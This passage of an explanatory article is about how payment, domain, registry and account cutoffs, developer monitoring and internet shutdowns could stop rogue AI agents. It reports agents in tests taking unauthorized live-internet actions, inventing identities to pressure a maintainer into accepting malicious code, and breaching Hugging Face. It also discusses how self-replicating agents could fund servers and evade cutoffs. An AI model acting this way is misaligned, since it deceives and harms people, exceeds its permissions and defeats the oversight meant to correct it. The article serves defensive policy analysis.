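The AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble with its own tests from 25 to 28 July. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. An agent using Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, the agent created a GitHub account and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI knows of no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes.

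GitHub could have closed the agent's accounts, but the agent could have opened more. Its plan needed the consent of the project's maintainer, whom it couldn't replace. The project was protected because a person had to approve each change. PyPI doesn't require such approval before it publishes a package.

### Four kinds of cutoff against the 2026 incidents

| Incident | Payment cutoff | Domain suspension | App store or registry removal | Account cutoff | What ended it |
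|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No effect | Only by suspending sites that many people use | No effect | Partly effective, because agents held many credentials | Hugging Face closed the service; OpenAI later shut down the models |
| Package on PyPI | Little effect; the agent found a free provider | No effect on publication, but perhaps on the collection of stolen data | Effective after an hour, too late for 15 systems | An email provider's phone check delayed it | PyPI removed the package |
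| Anthropic's other two incidents | No effect | No effect | No effect | Little effect; the agents used weak passwords and open systems | One agent stopped itself; the other model's runs carried on |
| Fake identities on GitHub | No effect | Only by suspending GitHub | No effect | Effective until the agent opened another account | A maintainer refused the code |

Payment cutoffs do badly here partly because all these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which told them to break into something, and somebody else paid for their computers. An agent that shops for its owner is more likely to overspend on a card that the owner or bank can block. These cases are better evidence about agents that escape during testing, which payment companies are poorly placed to stop.

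The developer is a much better place to stop an agent than an outside service. All of OpenAI's agents stopped when OpenAI stopped running its model, so no outside company had to find a chokepoint that the agents couldn't replace. But OpenAI lacked an early and accurate warning.

OpenAI now uses an AI system to monitor its agents' written reasoning and alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. A rule that favours pausing suits an internal test, where a false alarm only delays researchers.

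Monitoring also misses many attacks. Anthropic tested its system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. It missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Companies that use agents can buy emergency controls. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials involved. The company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only of credentials the product controls, and the agents that entered Hugging Face were using other people's credentials.

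### An agent that pays for its own servers

A developer can't switch off an agent that runs on computers the developer doesn't control. An agent could end up on such computers if someone stole the model's files, if an agent copied them out, or if the developer had published them, as DeepSeek does. Researchers call it rogue replication when such an agent also pays for its own servers and makes further copies of itself. Unlike the agents of July 2026, it would have to pay for those servers every month.

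In November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes described for METR how AI agents might earn money, for instance through email scams, use it to rent or buy computers, and hide those computers from the authorities. The three found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale. Their argument was about what could happen, and no model at the time could carry out the whole plan.

AISI tested parts of the plan in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that it published in April 2025. The tasks measure how well a model can get money and computing power, copy a model's files, install itself on new machines and keep running there. The best of the five models AISI tried, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent servers from cloud companies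 but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods.

Ten attempts is generous for something like an identity check. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). A cloud company that blocks an applicant after one or two failed checks would therefore stop such a model far more often than the score suggests, unless the model could apply elsewhere under another name.

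AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. The 2026 incidents suggest that money and identity checks were still obstacles, since Mythos 5, a much stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, couldn't get the money for a phone number. But that was one run, and the agent was trying to finish a test rather than build up an income.

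### Whether sellers of computing power could refuse it

AI safety researchers have argued online about how hard it would be to stop a self-funded agent from buying computing power. One side thinks it is hard to stop agents from stealing money but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on servers. A larger operation is also easier to detect and shut down, because more copies of the agent do more that people can notice.

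The other side replies that suitable chips are scattered around the world and mostly untracked. Agents could rent them from companies that barely check identities, hire people to buy them in shops, or set up fake start-ups to order them. One participant said they had just rented three servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, without any identity check. Agents could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so that discovering one wouldn't expose the rest.

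The two sides mean different things by stopping an agent. Those who think a complete shutdown would be difficult accept that the world could keep such agents to a small share of its chips, and don't claim the agents could compete with large companies. Those who think the purchases are easy to block are mainly concerned with whether agents can operate at a large scale. The dispute matters most for an agent that could do great damage while staying small.

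The larger the model an agent runs, the easier its payments are to notice. Suppose a large model's files take up 5 terabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory on the chips, so the agent would need at least eight servers, and ten would leave some room for its work. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, ten servers would cost $3,840 a day, or about $115,000 a month. A host, bank or stablecoin issuer has a fair chance of noticing a new customer that spends this much. A smaller model that fits on one server would cost $384 a day, which would look like a small software company's ordinary bill.

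Cutoffs could still eliminate such agents without reaching every copy. Each group of servers can be treated as a cell that lasts L days before someone shuts it down and needs c days to earn the money for a new cell and set it up. On average, each cell then produces about L/c others. If cells last 30 days and need 20 to fund and set up a copy, each produces 1.5, and after five generations there are more than seven cells for every one at the start. If faster cutoffs reduce a cell's life to 15 days, each produces 0.75, and after five generations fewer than a quarter as many cells are left. The holdbacks and closed accounts that hurt software pirates in 2011 affected the same two quantities by shortening the life of each account and making the next one more expensive.

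This model's weakness is that it uses averages. A few hosts that never act on complaints could shelter a few cells for years, and those cells could keep starting new ones. The spam shops of 2011 easily found such hosts and were limited instead by their ability to take payments. But they needed to take cards from the public, whereas a rogue agent could earn money one way and spend it another, including in bitcoin.

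In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, suggested building the cutoff into chips, which would run only with a valid licence. An agent could then buy a chip and still be unable to use it. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them. The proposal would not affect chips already sold unless their makers could add the restriction later.

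### Disrupting the whole domain name system

For the worst cases, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes cutting off what a powerful AI operating worldwide would need to survive: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. The cutoffs would come in stages, starting with isolating particular systems and ending with power cuts that would themselves cause catastrophic harm. The list does not include bank accounts or payment networks. Money would matter much less than electricity to a system that could keep going without human customers or suppliers. A payment cutoff is more useful against a rogue agent that still rents its servers.

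Gruetzemacher adds that after cutting such a system off, people would have to remove the remaining copies before restoring networks and power, or it could start again. Copies might remain hidden on ordinary devices, as the Conficker worm did for years.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. One option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do this: disrupting the domain name system, interfering with the routes that traffic takes between networks, and disconnecting cables and other equipment.

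Vermeer accepts that a global internet shutdown could slow a rogue AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But he finds major technical and practical barriers, expects severe disruption to essential services, and doubts that any shutdown would be complete, because the internet has redundant parts in many countries. He reaches similarly discouraging conclusions about nuclear explosions in space, which would damage electronics on the ground, and about AI tools built to hunt the rogue one. The paper is a preliminary assessment based on reasoning and earlier studies, because nobody can test a global shutdown.

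Disrupting domain names would also harm people more reliably than it would harm the AI. Browsers need domain names to find bank websites, and most email systems, card payments and hospital software need them too. A program that has stored the numerical addresses of its other copies can contact them without a domain name. Conficker C got around blocked names in a similar way.

The disruption would reach some computers later than others, because some would keep using stored answers for a while. It would also disable WannaCry's kill switch, so surviving copies of the worm could spread again. The engineers trying to find the AI would lose much of their email, software and remote access.
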